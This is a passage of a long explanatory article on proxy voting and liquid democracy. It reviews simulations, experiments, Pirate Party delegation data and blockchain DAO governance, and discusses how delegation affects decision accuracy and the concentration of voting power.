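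Li and Pournaras tested this with survey answers from 60,000 US adults on 34 policy questions, including guns, abortion and immigration. When they removed the half who knew least about politics, the majority changed on only one question, which left proxies just one result to correct. When the removed people instead delegated to better-informed respondents who voted according to their own views, the number of questions on which the majority differed from the full sample's rose from one to two.

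### Simulated proxies in a Swiss town

The budget vote in Aarau left more room for improvement. About 1,700 of roughly 14,000 eligible residents voted. Removing the less expert half of the 222 surveyed voters took funding from two of the sixteen funded projects, a boule project and the clothes exchange, and gave it to two others.

Li and Pournaras measured expertise with a score that gives 60% of its weight to how well people think they understand local politics and how confident they are discussing it. The rest covers how attached they feel to the town and how often they talk to its politicians, officials and residents. Li and Pournaras acknowledge that the score therefore partly measures self-confidence.

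The top tenth on this score, about 22 people, served as proxies for the 111 missing voters. Living in the same district as a missing voter doubled a proxy's chances of being picked, while every 20 years' difference in age, or two points' difference on an eleven-point left–right scale, cut them by nearly two thirds. Accuracy is again the share of project pairs ranked in the same order as when all 222 people vote. The figures below are averages over 50 rounds of choosing proxies and come from the November 2026 revision of Li and Pournaras's study, first posted that July.

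| How the proxies vote | Accuracy if no missing voter delegates | Accuracy if all delegate |
|---|---|---|
| According to their own opinion | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| The average of their followers' ballots | 0.847 | 0.908 |
| Only for projects that at least half their followers support | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| For the winners of a small election among their followers | 0.847 | 0.862 |

Proxies who followed their own opinion did worse than no proxies at all, so they failed even the easier comparison. (In a separate set of 40 runs, their accuracy was 0.83, also below 0.847.) The clothes exchange still went unfunded in 98% of the runs and the boule project in 90%. The experts made up 10% of the 222 but had given these projects only 4% and 5% of their points, so even the closest available match was often someone who didn't want them. When proxies cast the average ballot, both projects regained funding every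 time.

More delegation doesn't always improve accuracy. The three methods that follow the followers' wishes are all more accurate than voting without proxies once 10% of the missing voters delegate. The average ballot is the most accurate method from 30% upwards, while the other two peak at an accuracy of about 0.90 when 20% to 40% delegate and then decline. At 20%, about 22 people delegate to 22 proxies, so a typical proxy represents one or two people and can follow their wishes closely. At 100%, a proxy represents five people on average, and a project that only one or two of the five want drops off the ballot if half of them have to support it.

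In the July version, proxies who followed their own opinion *improved* accuracy, from 0.729 to 0.790. That version used the result of all 1,704 ballots as its benchmark and recorded only which projects voters supported. The revision uses the 222 and takes account of how many points each project got. Whether proxies appear to help or hurt can therefore depend on the benchmark and other details of the design, and a difference of a few hundredths in either direction is weak evidence.

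All 222 people voted, so none of the "missing" voters had really abstained, and nobody actually chose a proxy. The 89 voters in the middle of the expertise ranking cast ballots but could not act as proxies, although many absent voters might have found a closer match among them.

Li and Pournaras repeated the exercise on twenty participatory budgeting votes in Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, with 6,000 to 96,000 voters each. They had no surveys for these votes, so they treated people who had approved few projects as the less expert half. Proxies who followed their own opinion had a median effect of zero on accuracy, with changes ranging from a 14% loss to a 3% gain. Proxies can recover only the accuracy that low turnout has lost, so if the absent members want much the same as the voters, proxies can at best leave accuracy unchanged.

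### Showing or hiding delegations

To simulate a platform that shows delegations while people are still choosing, Li and Pournaras let the missing voters choose one after another and multiplied each proxy's chances by

(1 + followers so far)^h

With h = 0, popularity has no effect, as when the platform hides delegations until the votes are counted. With h = 1, a proxy who already has nine followers is ten times as likely to be picked as one who has none but is equally similar to the voter. Nobody has measured h for delegation. In other online networks, the comparable figure ranges from 0 to about 1.5.

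In Aarau, the most popular proxy received 14% of the delegations when delegations were hidden and 64% at h = 1.5. Accuracy fell by 7% over the same range when proxies voted according to their own opinion. At h = 3, well above the plausible range, one proxy received 94% of the delegations and accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.76. The funded projects also varied much more from run to run at that level, depending on who had chosen first. When popularity had only a weak influence, the July version found no significant difference between visible delegations (0.797) and hidden ones (0.790).

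Chains of delegation make the concentration much worse. In a separate simulation with 150 voters who could pass votes on, one person ended up with almost all the votes when delegations were visible. The effective number of delegates, which Li and Pournaras calculate from the proxies' shares of the votes, was close to 1. When delegations were hidden, it was about 10, and the largest proxy held 24% of the votes.

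To test what happens when popular proxies fail to vote, Li and Pournaras removed the 30% of Aarau proxies who had the most followers. With hidden delegations, 30% of all ballots went uncounted, and with visible ones at h = 1.5, 51% did. Letting people name up to three proxies in order of preference cut the loss under hidden delegations to 21%. Letting them also fill in a backup ballot, counted only if none of their named proxies voted, cut it to 2.7%. The rest was the missing proxies' own votes, which no rule can recover. But a backup ballot requires absent members to decide on the projects themselves, and many people appoint a proxy to avoid doing that.

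## Whether voters delegate to the right people, and in the right numbers

In the Aarau simulations, a computer picked every proxy. Members of a real body would have to work out who is better informed or thinks as they do. They would also have to judge whether so many others have already delegated that one more delegation would do harm. In experiments since 2022, participants were fairly good at identifying suitable proxies but bad at judging when another delegation would do harm.

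### Choosing among people one knows

In the experiments of Berinsky and colleagues, the 168 participants chose proxies from groups of people who already knew each other. An earlier study with the same design, *Liquid Democracy in Practice* by Revel, Halpern and colleagues, recruited 101 participants in groups of 11 to 32 through universities, companies and associations in Morocco, the United States, France and the Netherlands.

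Participants read a short description of a task, such as naming the country where a landmark stands. They then either voted on all of its questions or named someone in the group to vote for them, and they saw the questions only if they voted. At the end, the researchers gave those who had delegated "additional questions", which were the ones they had delegated. Each group produced two results for the same questions, one with delegation and one with everybody voting. The researchers also used the full set of answers to estimate each person's competence. The tasks in the earlier study covered landmarks, film music, English idioms, sports results and a ball hidden under cups.

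In the earlier study, as in the later one, votes generally moved from less to more competent people. Some of these choices were probably easy, such as guessing who would know the idioms, since only 29% of the 101 participants were native English speakers.

The evidence that the groups' decisions improved is weaker. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that groups were more likely to find the truth with delegation than with direct voting, but Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that the share of correct answers was not significantly higher. The participants cast over 11,000 votes but produced only 62 patterns of delegation, too few to reliably detect a gain of a few percentage points.

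The question format also left little room for a gain. In the earlier study, the researchers turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions by picking one answer at random, as in "Is this famous landmark from Brazil?" With four possible answers, someone who always said no would be right about three quarters of the time, so a group that knew nothing about landmarks could score well without a proxy.

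### Labelled experts and coloured boxes

Mooers and colleagues made it easy to find a good proxy, so their experiments mainly test whether the right number of people delegate. (Their paper first appeared in December 2022 as *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, and the results below come from the June 2026 revision.)

In the first experiment, 300 people, most of them students, looked for a prize hidden in a green or a purple box. In each round, every participant received a private message suggesting a colour and learned how likely it was to be right. One member in five was a publicly labelled expert, whose message was right 70% of the time. For everyone else, the figure was spread evenly between 50% and 70%, and only they knew their own. The group chose a box by majority vote, and everyone earned the same amount if it held the prize.

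In some rounds, non-experts could delegate their votes, and a computer assigned each delegated vote to an expert at random. In other rounds, they could abstain instead. The researchers worked out how participants should behave to be right as often as possible, assuming all non-experts follow the same rule.

| Group | Non-experts may | Who should do so | Share of non-experts | Correct if they do | Correct if everyone votes |
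|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 1 expert | delegate | those below 54.3% | 21.5% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 members, 1 expert | abstain | those below 58.0% | 40% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| 15 members, 3 experts | delegate | those below 53.2% | 16% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| 15 members, 3 experts | abstain | those below 58.1% | 40% | 84.9% | 83.2% |

People should delegate only if the message they receive is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Even then, the group gains little more than one percentage point, and it can lose far more if people misjudge the accuracy below which they should delegate. In the groups of 15, the largest possible loss from delegating too much is more than six times the largest possible gain.

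Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained at close to the ideal rate. The difference was clearest among non-experts whose own message was at least 65% reliable, who had almost nothing to gain from deferring to an expert. In groups of five, 37% of them delegated when they could, and 9% abstained when they could.

The effect on accuracy was small. More than 70% of decisions came out the same with delegation as with everyone voting, and the rest were too few to distinguish a real difference from chance. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated the whole experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from their data, keeping all of each participant's choices together. They compared the rules on the decisions where the results differed.

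In groups of five, everyone voting came out ahead of delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments. Its typical lead was 54% to 46% on the disputed decisions, which made up about a quarter of the total. Delegation therefore cost these groups roughly two correct decisions in a hundred. (The paper's introduction says that universal voting was right in more than two thirds of disputed decisions, but two thirds is roughly the share of simulated experiments in which it came out ahead.)

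### Moving dots

People rarely know their own competence as a number, and seeing "55%" next to "70%" may itself push them to delegate. The second experiment therefore gave 550 people recruited online a visual task. Three hundred dots appeared on a screen for one second. Most moved at random, but 3% or 5% moved together, and participants had to say whether those dots were going left or right.

Each participant did this 120 times in the part of the experiment that counted for the group. After each answer, participants in some groups chose whether to vote or delegate, and those in other groups chose whether to vote or abstain. The experts, the 20% of each group with the best recent results, always voted. Groups had 5, 15 or 125 members.

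The experts were not much more accurate than the non-experts. They were right 63% of the time against 58% in the easier version, and 59% against 55.5% in the harder one. Participants judged their own accuracy almost exactly but thought the experts were right about 70% of the time. They therefore believed that an expert was 13 to 15 points more accurate than themselves, when the real lead was 3.5 to 5 points.

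The regression estimates imply that people delegated about half of the time, whereas those who could abstain did so 27% to 32% of the time. Delegation again did worse than universal voting, and more clearly than in the first experiment. Abstention did roughly as well as universal voting.

| Task and group size | Simulated experiments in which everyone voting beat delegation | Simulated experiments in which everyone voting beat abstention |
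|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

### Too many delegations or too much weight

Meir attributes the harm in these results to the number of people who delegated, not to concentrated power. Mooers and colleagues themselves say that the many delegations gave the experts too much weight. The two readings are compatible, because in a small group very few delegations can give one person control.

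In a group of five with one expert, two delegations give the expert three of the five votes. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 71.7% when everyone votes. If non-experts delegate at the ideal rate, two or more of them delegate in about 20% of decisions. At double that rate, the low end of what participants did, two or more delegate in 58% of decisions.

Abstention makes it possible to separate the two kinds of harm. Suppose a group of five has one expert who is right 70% of the time, two members who are each right 65% of the time and two who are each right 55% of the time. The two weakest members give up their votes, and a coin toss settles ties.

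| Weakest members who give up their vote | Correct if they delegate | Correct if they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| One | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| Both | 70.0% | 74.1% |

When both give up their votes, the group loses the same two opinions either way, so the four-point gap comes entirely from the expert's extra weight. A single delegation helps, though, because it gives the expert more influence without giving them control.

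Meir is right that nobody in these experiments became too powerful by being popular, because the computer distributed delegated votes among the experts at random. But heavy delegation reduces the effective number of votes even when it is spread out. In the group of 125, if half of the 100 non-experts delegate to the 25 experts, the effective number falls from 125 to about 48. A rough calculation with the accuracies from the harder version gives a 92% chance of a correct decision when everyone votes and 86% with delegation. To offset this loss, the experts would have needed a lead in accuracy of nine or ten points instead of 3.5.

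Mooers and colleagues suggest that people over-delegate because they compare only themselves with the expert. If only two people are involved, someone who is right 55% of the time should delegate to someone who is right 70% of the time. But this comparison leaves out everyone else, including others who are deciding whether to delegate. Abstaining instead prompts people to think about who will decide. The pattern among participants with good messages fits this explanation. In the box experiment, participants learned after every round how many others had delegated, but they hardly adjusted their behaviour.

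The researchers reject another explanation, that people find abstaining shameful and delegating respectable. If that were the reason, participants would have abstained too rarely, but they abstained about as often as they should have.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Boxes | Dots | Groups of acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | 550 | 168 |
| Group size | 5 or 15 | 5, 15 or 125 | at most 50 |
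| Who could become a proxy | a labelled fifth of the group | a labelled fifth of the group | anyone in the group |
| Who picked the proxy | a computer, at random | a computer, at random | the person delegating |
| Average lead of experts over others | 10 points | 3.5 to 5 points | not fixed in advance |
| Delegation compared with everyone voting | slightly worse | worse | better, but not significantly |

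People delegated at similar rates, about half the time with the dots and 46% of the time among the acquaintances, so the difference probably has more to do with the task. Nearly everyone sees moving dots about equally badly, so an expert has little to offer. Knowledge of film music or basketball varies much more, and a proxy who knows the subject may be right far more often than the person delegating.

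Friends and colleagues also know things about each other that a label doesn't convey. The label in the dot experiment was based on 40 recent answers, which depended a good deal on luck, so the people who earned it tended to do worse afterwards than their scores suggested. A colleague who always wins the film quiz has a longer record than that. But members of a large association don't know most of the other members, and a candidate's title or reputation may mislead them as the label misled people in the dot experiment.

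Participants in the acquaintance groups also delegated a whole set of questions before seeing any of them, as people do when they appoint a proxy in advance. In the dot experiment, participants decided whether to delegate each time, after forming their own view. The acquaintance groups are therefore closer to real proxy voting, but they provide much weaker evidence about accuracy.

All of these participants had turned up and were paying attention. The sample left out people who would have ignored the vote, who are the ones proxy voting is supposed to reach.

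### Members who have views on only some of the issues

On matters of preference, a member also has to find out whether a proxy wants the same things, which is hard when there are dozens of proposals and the member has thought about only a few. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) models this situation. In the model, proxies publish their votes on every issue, and a member accepts only a proxy who agrees with them on enough of the issues the member has a view on.

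A simple count shows how far such a threshold can protect members. Suppose that everyone delegates and that each member agrees with their proxy on at least a share t of the issues they know, which are the same for all. Then at most a share 1 − t of all votes go against the wishes of the person they belong to. If at least a share q of the members are on the same side of every issue, reversing one result takes q − 1/2 of the votes on it. The share of results that proxies can reverse is therefore at most

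(1 − t) / (q − 1/2)

If members insist on 90% agreement and every majority is at least 90%, proxies can reverse at most a quarter of the results. With 75% agreement and majorities of 75%, the formula gives 1, meaning proxies could reverse every result. The formula describes the worst case, in which members' disagreements with their proxies fall on the same issues. For example, if all members accept the same proxy because they agree with it on four issues out of five, and they all disagree with it on the fifth, the proxy can pass a proposal that every member opposes.

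The threshold doesn't guarantee that a proxy will agree with the member on issues the member hasn't thought about. It helps only as far as agreement on known issues predicts agreement on the others. For example, if half of the available proxies are like-minded and agree with the member on 80% of all issues, and the other half agree on 40%, a proxy picked at random agrees with the member 60% of the time.

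| Issues the member knows | Agreement required | Agreement with an accepted proxy on other issues | Like-minded proxies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 69% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 76% | 49% |
| 9 | 6 of 9 | 76% | 9% |

A member who knows nine issues can find a good proxy while rejecting few suitable ones. To choose equally well, a member who knows only three must reject half of the like-minded proxies, and may then find nobody acceptable. So the members who most need a proxy, those who know the fewest issues, are the least able to check whether one is suitable.

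This weakness resembles the one in the Aarau simulations, where proxies of similar age and politics often didn't support the clothes exchange. A member who cares about one particular project can look up how a proxy would vote on it. If they haven't heard of the project yet, agreeing with a proxy on schools and roads may not help them much to predict that proxy's vote.

### Whether proxies draw away people who would have voted

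Many writers on politics and organisations value voting as civic participation, regardless of the quality of the result. On that view, Meir argues, delegation may worsen the low participation it is meant to remedy. Ideally, only people who would otherwise not vote would appoint a proxy, but if delegating is easy, some who would have informed themselves and voted may delegate too. Meir adds that delegation can weaken accountability, as others have argued about delegation outside voting.

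The dot experiment suggests how large this effect could be. One group of participants could delegate and another could abstain, but both came from the same pool and saw the same kind of dots. If the two groups were alike, about three in ten of the people who would have voted under the abstention rule delegated when they had that option instead.

This rate would produce a mixed result in a real association. Suppose 90 of 1,000 members usually vote. Once proxies are available, 27 of these voters delegate, and so do 91 of the 910 members who didn't vote before. The number of votes cast rises from 90 to 181, but only 63 people now consider the question, and the effective number of votes can't be higher than 63. The result may represent the members better on a matter of preference but be less reliable on a question with a correct answer.

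One reply to Meir's objection is that choosing a proxy is a way of taking part. According to Revel and colleagues, supporters of liquid democracy ask voters to know who is knowledgeable instead of knowing the issue. Their participants could do that to some extent. But someone who named a proxy years ago and has since forgotten is hardly more engaged than someone who never votes.

A second reply is that uninformed votes help no one. Mooers and colleagues note that when everybody wants the right answer, voting on weak information can make everyone worse off, which Strnad calls the "flooding danger". This answers the worry about accuracy but not the one about legitimacy, because a body may decide well and still lose its members' trust if most of them have stopped following the issues.

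Meir wants organisers to use delegation with care, and proposes letting each additional follower add less to a proxy's weight. Members could still delegate to a well-known proxy with almost no effort, but they would have more influence if they looked for a proxy with fewer followers, and more still if they learned enough to vote themselves. It is unclear whether members would respond in this way. In the box experiment, people who delegated too often ignored information about how many others were delegating, so they might also ignore a rule that gives them less influence when they choose a popular proxy.

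### Artificial delegates

An absent member could also leave the vote to software. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated group voting under several rules, most of them designed to give every member a fair share of successes over time. When a member is absent, a program trained to predict that member's preferences votes instead. Each program represents only one person, so no delegate accumulates votes.

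Absences made the results less fair. Groups received less than their proportional share more often, some members went longer without a result they liked, and influence became more unequal. With artificial delegates, these measures typically did not differ significantly from those at full turnout. The delegates learn from past votes, so they can still misjudge members who have cast few.

Meir accepts that such software might improve results but expects it to reduce engagement and accountability further, as human proxies may. Meir considers it suitable for tuning a recommendation system or a car's safety settings, but not for budgets, education policy or presidential elections, where participation is valuable in itself. For those, Meir would rather use learned preferences to help people vote, as voting advice websites do. For instance, a program could show members what their peers prefer and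 let the members decide.

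## How much power proxies gather in practice

A human proxy can cast hundreds of votes, whereas software that stands in for one absent member casts one. Each of the proxy's votes also counts for more when few people vote. For example, an association of 10,000 members might have 1,200 who vote in person and 800 who appoint proxies from among those voters. If 500 of the 800 choose the same person, that proxy casts 501 votes, including their own. That is 5% of the membership's votes but 25% of the 2,000 votes cast. The proxy loses only if at least 1,001 of the other 1,499 votes go the other way, a margin of about two to one. If the 8,000 members who didn't vote had also voted, opposition from 53% of the other votes would be enough.

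This concentration of votes can make the group less accurate on a question with a correct answer. Suppose everybody, including the proxy, has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the 1,200 vote without any delegations, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. With the delegations, about 824 of the other 1,499 votes are correct on average. That is too few to outvote the proxy when the proxy is wrong, but more than enough to win when the proxy is right, so the group is right only about 55% of the time. The proxy almost always decides the result despite being far from a majority, and even though the effective number of votes is about 16 if the other 300 delegations go to 300 different voters.

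### Weight and power

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure power separately from voting weight. For each voter, the *Banzhaf index* counts the combinations of other voters' choices in which that voter's own vote decides the outcome. Dividing each count by the sum of all the counts gives power shares that add up to 1.

Suppose four voters with weights of 45, 20, 20 and 15 decide by simple majority. For any one voter, the other three can vote yes or no in eight combinations. The largest voter decides the outcome in six of them, all except the two in which the others agree. Each smaller voter decides it in only two, when the largest voter is on one side and the remaining two are on the other. Dividing each count by the total of 12 gives power shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the voter with 15 votes has as much power as those with 20. With eleven more votes, the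 largest voter could outvote the other three together and would have all the power.

By the same count, the largest voter has a six in eight chance of being decisive if the other three vote by tossing coins. But coin tossing is a poor model of a large membership, because thousands of coins almost never split as unevenly as 53 to 47. Under that model, the association's proxy is practically always decisive, even at full turnout. The economist Lloyd Shapley's 1954 index is more useful. It equals the chance of being decisive when all the other voters have the same probability of voting yes, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

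| | 2,000 votes cast | All 10,000 votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's share of the votes | 25% | 5% |
| Opposition needed among the other votes | 67% | 53% |
| Chance of being decisive if the others toss coins | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Chance of being decisive if the others' support is equally likely to be any percentage | 33% | 5% |

The last row follows from the second. At low turnout, the proxy decides the outcome whenever the others' support lies between 33% and 67%. At full turnout, the proxy decides only when that support lies between 47% and 53%. The same 501 votes are therefore about six times as likely to decide the outcome at low turnout.

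### The Pirate Party's super-voters

The German Pirate Party left the most detailed record of transitive delegation among equal members. From 2010 it used the LiquidFeedback platform to survey its members' opinions and develop its programme. Members could delegate their votes on one issue, on a subject area or on everything, and could take them back at any time. All votes were public but cast under pseudonyms.

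In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Kling, Kunegis and colleagues analysed daily copies of the database from August 2010 to November 2013. The platform had 13,836 registered users, and the database contained 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

Delegated votes eventually made up about 80% of the total. Most voters held none, but 38 people held more than 100 at some point. Inequality rose over time, and mutual delegations among small groups of friends gave way to one-way delegations to a few "super-voters". Kling and colleagues fit a power law to the weights and found an exponent of 1.38, which implies more extreme weights than any of the models of Berinsky and colleagues can produce. The fit must be rough, though, because that exponent implies that only about 31% of voters held no delegated votes, when in fact most held none.

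Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* that the professor whose vote was "like a decree" held no office in the party. They worry that super-voters are attractive targets for bribes and could settle matters among themselves in private. A member who notices a suspicious vote can withdraw the delegation, but the damage may already be done.

### How often they could decide, and how often they did

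Kling and colleagues separate two kinds of power. A voter has *potential power* over a ballot if they could have changed the result by voting the other way. They have *exercised power* if the result would have been different without their votes. Suppose a proxy holds 25 votes and the other votes split 40 to 35 in favour of a proposal that needs a simple majority. The proxy has potential power whichever way they vote, but exercises it only by voting no, which defeats the proposal 60 to 40. If they vote yes, it passes 65 to 35, as it would have without them.

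In the Pirate Party, a voter's potential power grew roughly in proportion to their voting weight, and faster than the Banzhaf and Shapley indices predict. The party usually required a two-thirds majority. If members had voted by coin toss, support would have averaged 50% and rarely come near two-thirds, but they approved about 71% of proposals on average, so a super-voter could often decide the result. An index that combines Shapley's assumption of a shared opinion with this tendency to approve predicted potential power best.

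Exercised power grew much more slowly. Powerful voters overturned the result in only 34% of the ballots they could have decided, and super-voters did so relatively less often than ordinary delegates. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters "use their power wisely", which they attribute to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of immediately losing delegations.

The evidence for restraint is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A proxy who voted by coin toss would overturn about half of the results they could decide, so 0.34 should be compared with 0.5, not 1. Even 0.5 is too high for a party that approves most proposals. If a proxy votes for three quarters of proposals, and three quarters would pass without the proxy, the two would disagree 37.5% of the time by chance. Much of the apparent restraint could therefore come from proxies and other voters both tending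 to vote yes.

Receiving delegations did seem to change how people voted, however. People who went on to receive many delegations had approved proposals about as often as anyone else, but became more likely to vote yes afterwards. Using a regression, Kling and colleagues estimate an approval rate of 69% for someone with only their own vote and 76% for someone with a weight of 100. They suggest that people with many votes are reluctant to block a proposal alone. The two-thirds rule makes that easy to do. In the association with 2,000 votes cast, a proposal that the proxy opposes needs the support of 89% of the other votes, compared with 56% if the proxy backs it.

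Kling and colleagues argue that these extra yes votes stabilised the system. Members became more critical with experience, and the approval rate among votes they cast themselves fell from about 80% to below 50%. With delegated votes included, the rate settled at about 70%, so proposals could still pass. The record can't show whether inactive members would have become just as critical had they kept voting. If so, delegates were approving proposals that those members would have rejected.

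Super-voters may also have reduced participation on the party's platform. Kling and colleagues report that many users became inactive during a debate about whether the system was still democratic. But they counted a user as inactive after 180 days without logging in, and the number of active users fell sharply 180 days after a party congress for which members had used the platform to prepare proposals. Some users may have had no reason to return after the congress.

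### Organisations where votes follow wealth

Much more data comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. DAOs control software such as currency exchanges and lending services, along with treasuries that can hold billions of dollars. Members buy or earn tokens, and each token usually carries one vote. A person with a million tokens therefore has a million votes before anyone delegates to them, much like a large shareholder.

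Three studies describe how concentrated these votes are. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) covers the lending service Compound, the exchange Uniswap and the naming service ENS. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 organisations with large treasuries. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 organisations selected from all those listed on the governance platform Tally, and 52 of the 54 had usable data on delegates.

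| | Fritsch and colleagues | Pahari and colleagues | Madhwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of data | March 2022 | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Organisations | 3 | 48 | 54 |
| Concentration | 8, 11 and 18 delegates hold a majority | the ten largest hold over half the votes in 39 of 48 | the largest delegate holds 41.6% of delegated votes and the ten largest 97.8% (medians) |
| Participation | under 10% of tokens vote, on average, in Compound and Uniswap | 21% of tokens in circulation are registered to vote, on average, where registration is necessary | votes cast equal 4.3% of tokens (median) |

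These samples differ too much to show a trend, but all of them have few votes and high concentration. Madhwal and colleagues also add up the squares of the delegates' shares, which gives one divided by the effective number of votes. The median of 0.252 corresponds to an effective number of about 4, and the range runs from 1 to about 42. In theory, delegation spreads power in large electorates, so votes in bigger organisations should be less concentrated. Across 28 organisations, those with a higher market value had more delegates, but their votes were not detectably less concentrated. With so few organisations, only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

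*The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) reports that large delegates vote more often than others, so the largest delegates' share of votes cast is probably higher than their share of votes delegated. One exception was Uniswap's second-largest delegate in 2022, which had never used its nearly 12.8 million votes, roughly 6% of all those delegated.

Some organisations are hardly active, which may inflate the figures. Only 25 of the 54 that Madhwal and colleagues studied had completed a vote in the previous year.

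### Deciding alone

A single delegate can often make a vote valid. Most of these organisations set a *quorum*, a minimum number of votes for a decision to count. Among the 38 for which Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with delegates' votes, the largest delegate could reach it alone in 24. The proportion was similar among recently active organisations (14 of 23). Other delegates can still outvote the largest one, but if they stay away, it can decide alone. In another 11 organisations, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes together, so no vote could be valid until more holders delegated.

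Fritsch and colleagues applied the Pirate Party measures to Compound and Uniswap. In Compound, four of the largest delegates held most of the potential power, and one of them could have changed the result of five of the nine proposals they voted on. As in the Pirate Party, exercised power was far smaller than potential power. The largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, voted differently from the small ones on only 6 of Compound's 84 proposals and one of Uniswap's ten. On that Uniswap proposal, 50.5% of the large delegates' votes and 34.5% of the small delegates' votes were in favour.

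This agreement doesn't mean that large delegates hold back either. At Uniswap, a proposal must pass two preliminary polls before the binding vote, so many contested ideas probably never get that far. Small delegates can also see how large ones voted and may not bother to oppose a result they can't change.

### How much of this comes from delegation

A large delegate isn't necessarily a popular one. In the three organisations of Fritsch and colleagues, a holder has to delegate before voting, so an owner who wants to vote with their own tokens must first delegate to an address of their own. In Compound and Uniswap, delegates who received less than half of their votes from a single holder controlled under 10% of the votes. In ENS, which had distributed its tokens more evenly, they controlled about 60%. Most of the concentration in Compound and Uniswap may therefore be wealth. (Votes were slightly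 less unequally distributed among delegates than tokens were among holders in all three.)

Pahari and colleagues estimate how much delegation concentrates power by comparing the ten largest voters' share with and without it. Delegation raised that share by more than 5 percentage points in a fifth of the organisations, and by 19.5 points in Gitcoin, a grant-making organisation. In about 40% of the organisations that allow delegation, it made hardly any difference because few token holders used it. These organisations don't let delegates pass votes on, so concentration can't increase through long chains like those in the Pirate Party.

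The clearest case of over-powerful proxies arises when token holders hand their votes to an intermediary for financial reasons. Organisations such as Curve share profits with holders according to their voting power, which depends on how long they lock up their tokens, up to four years at Curve. Holders who want the income without the wait give their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profit and keeps the votes. Convex controls 53% of the votes in Curve, and similar intermediaries control 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer. Each can therefore win every simple-majority vote in that organisation. Holders did not choose these intermediaries for their competence or shared views, so neither of the main arguments for proxies applies.

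Uniswap's token holders chose their delegates, but not obviously on merit. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), an earlier study found that delegations went disproportionately to delegates with few tokens of their own and to those with links to major venture capital firms. Delegates whose past proposals had succeeded also attracted more delegations.

*Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) gives a theoretical defense of delegation. In its model, which has one dominant holder, delegating to random voters can break that holder's dominance and never makes the majority's preferred option less likely to win. For example, suppose one holder votes with 60 tokens and forty others vote with one each. If the owners of 60 more tokens delegate to random voters, the large holder gains one or two votes, and their share falls from 60% to about 38%. The result depends on delegators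 ignoring who is already powerful, and the Uniswap pattern gives reason to doubt that they do.

*DAO Decentralization* (2023) treats all inactive tokens as one bloc. Delegation spreads that bloc's votes over several delegates, so measured concentration falls as long as no delegate grows too big. The paper concludes that delegation helps most when apathy is high. But inactive members can't outvote anyone. In the association of 10,000, delegation shrinks the inactive bloc from 8,800 to 8,000, an improvement by this measure, while the effective number of votes among those cast falls from 1,200 to about 16.

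The political economist Andrew Hall, in *Liquid democracy in the wild*, a talk published by the cryptocurrency investor a16z, argues that the basic obstacle is low participation rather than excessive delegation. But the two problems are hard to separate, since 500 delegations make a proxy powerful in the association because 8,000 members neither vote nor delegate.

### Accuracy without a known answer

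None of these votes has a known correct answer, and nobody asked the members who stayed away what they wanted. The records therefore measure the proxies' power directly, but accuracy can be judged only through indirect comparisons.

When Kling and colleagues removed all delegations from the Pirate Party's ballots, 84.9% of the results stayed the same, so delegation made no difference to whether those results matched what all the members would have chosen. On the other 15.1%, nearly a thousand proposals, either the result with delegation or the result without it matches the full-turnout result. Delegation therefore raised or lowered the share of matching results by at most 15.1 percentage points. If the result with delegation was the matching one in 60% of the changed cases, the net gain would be about 3 more matching results per 100 proposals.

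The voting record suggests that delegating represents members' views somewhat better than abstaining. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegate 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random voters. Strnad showed that abstaining has the same effect as spreading one's vote over all active voters, so the 51% describes roughly how well an abstainer's implied vote fits their views. Delegating to the person they chose improves the fit by a modest ten percentage points. These figures come from members who were active enough to have a voting record, and the fit could be better or worse for people who never vote.

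It also carries a larger risk of exaggerating the followers' margin. If 305 of the proxy's 500 followers in the association agree with the proxy on a proposal and 195 disagree, their true margin is 110 votes, but the count records a margin of 500. Those extra 390 votes can defeat a majority among the other voters, even though the proxy voted as most followers wished.

The full-turnout benchmark is different for the blockchain organisations because it is the result if every token voted, and a few people own most of the tokens. A vote decided by a handful of large delegates may match that benchmark well but be a poor guide to what most members want.

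## How strategic voters and proxies change the result

Uniswap's small delegates may abstain because their own votes would not change the result, a habit voting theorists call *lazy bias*. A proxy may shift position to win followers, and a member may delegate just to save effort. Each of these choices depends on what others do, so theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own.

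### Who stays at home

Cohensius and colleagues add lazy bias to their model of positions on a line. The members who could attend know one another's positions, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own. Under the median rule without proxies, everyone except the member with the lowest position ends up staying home.

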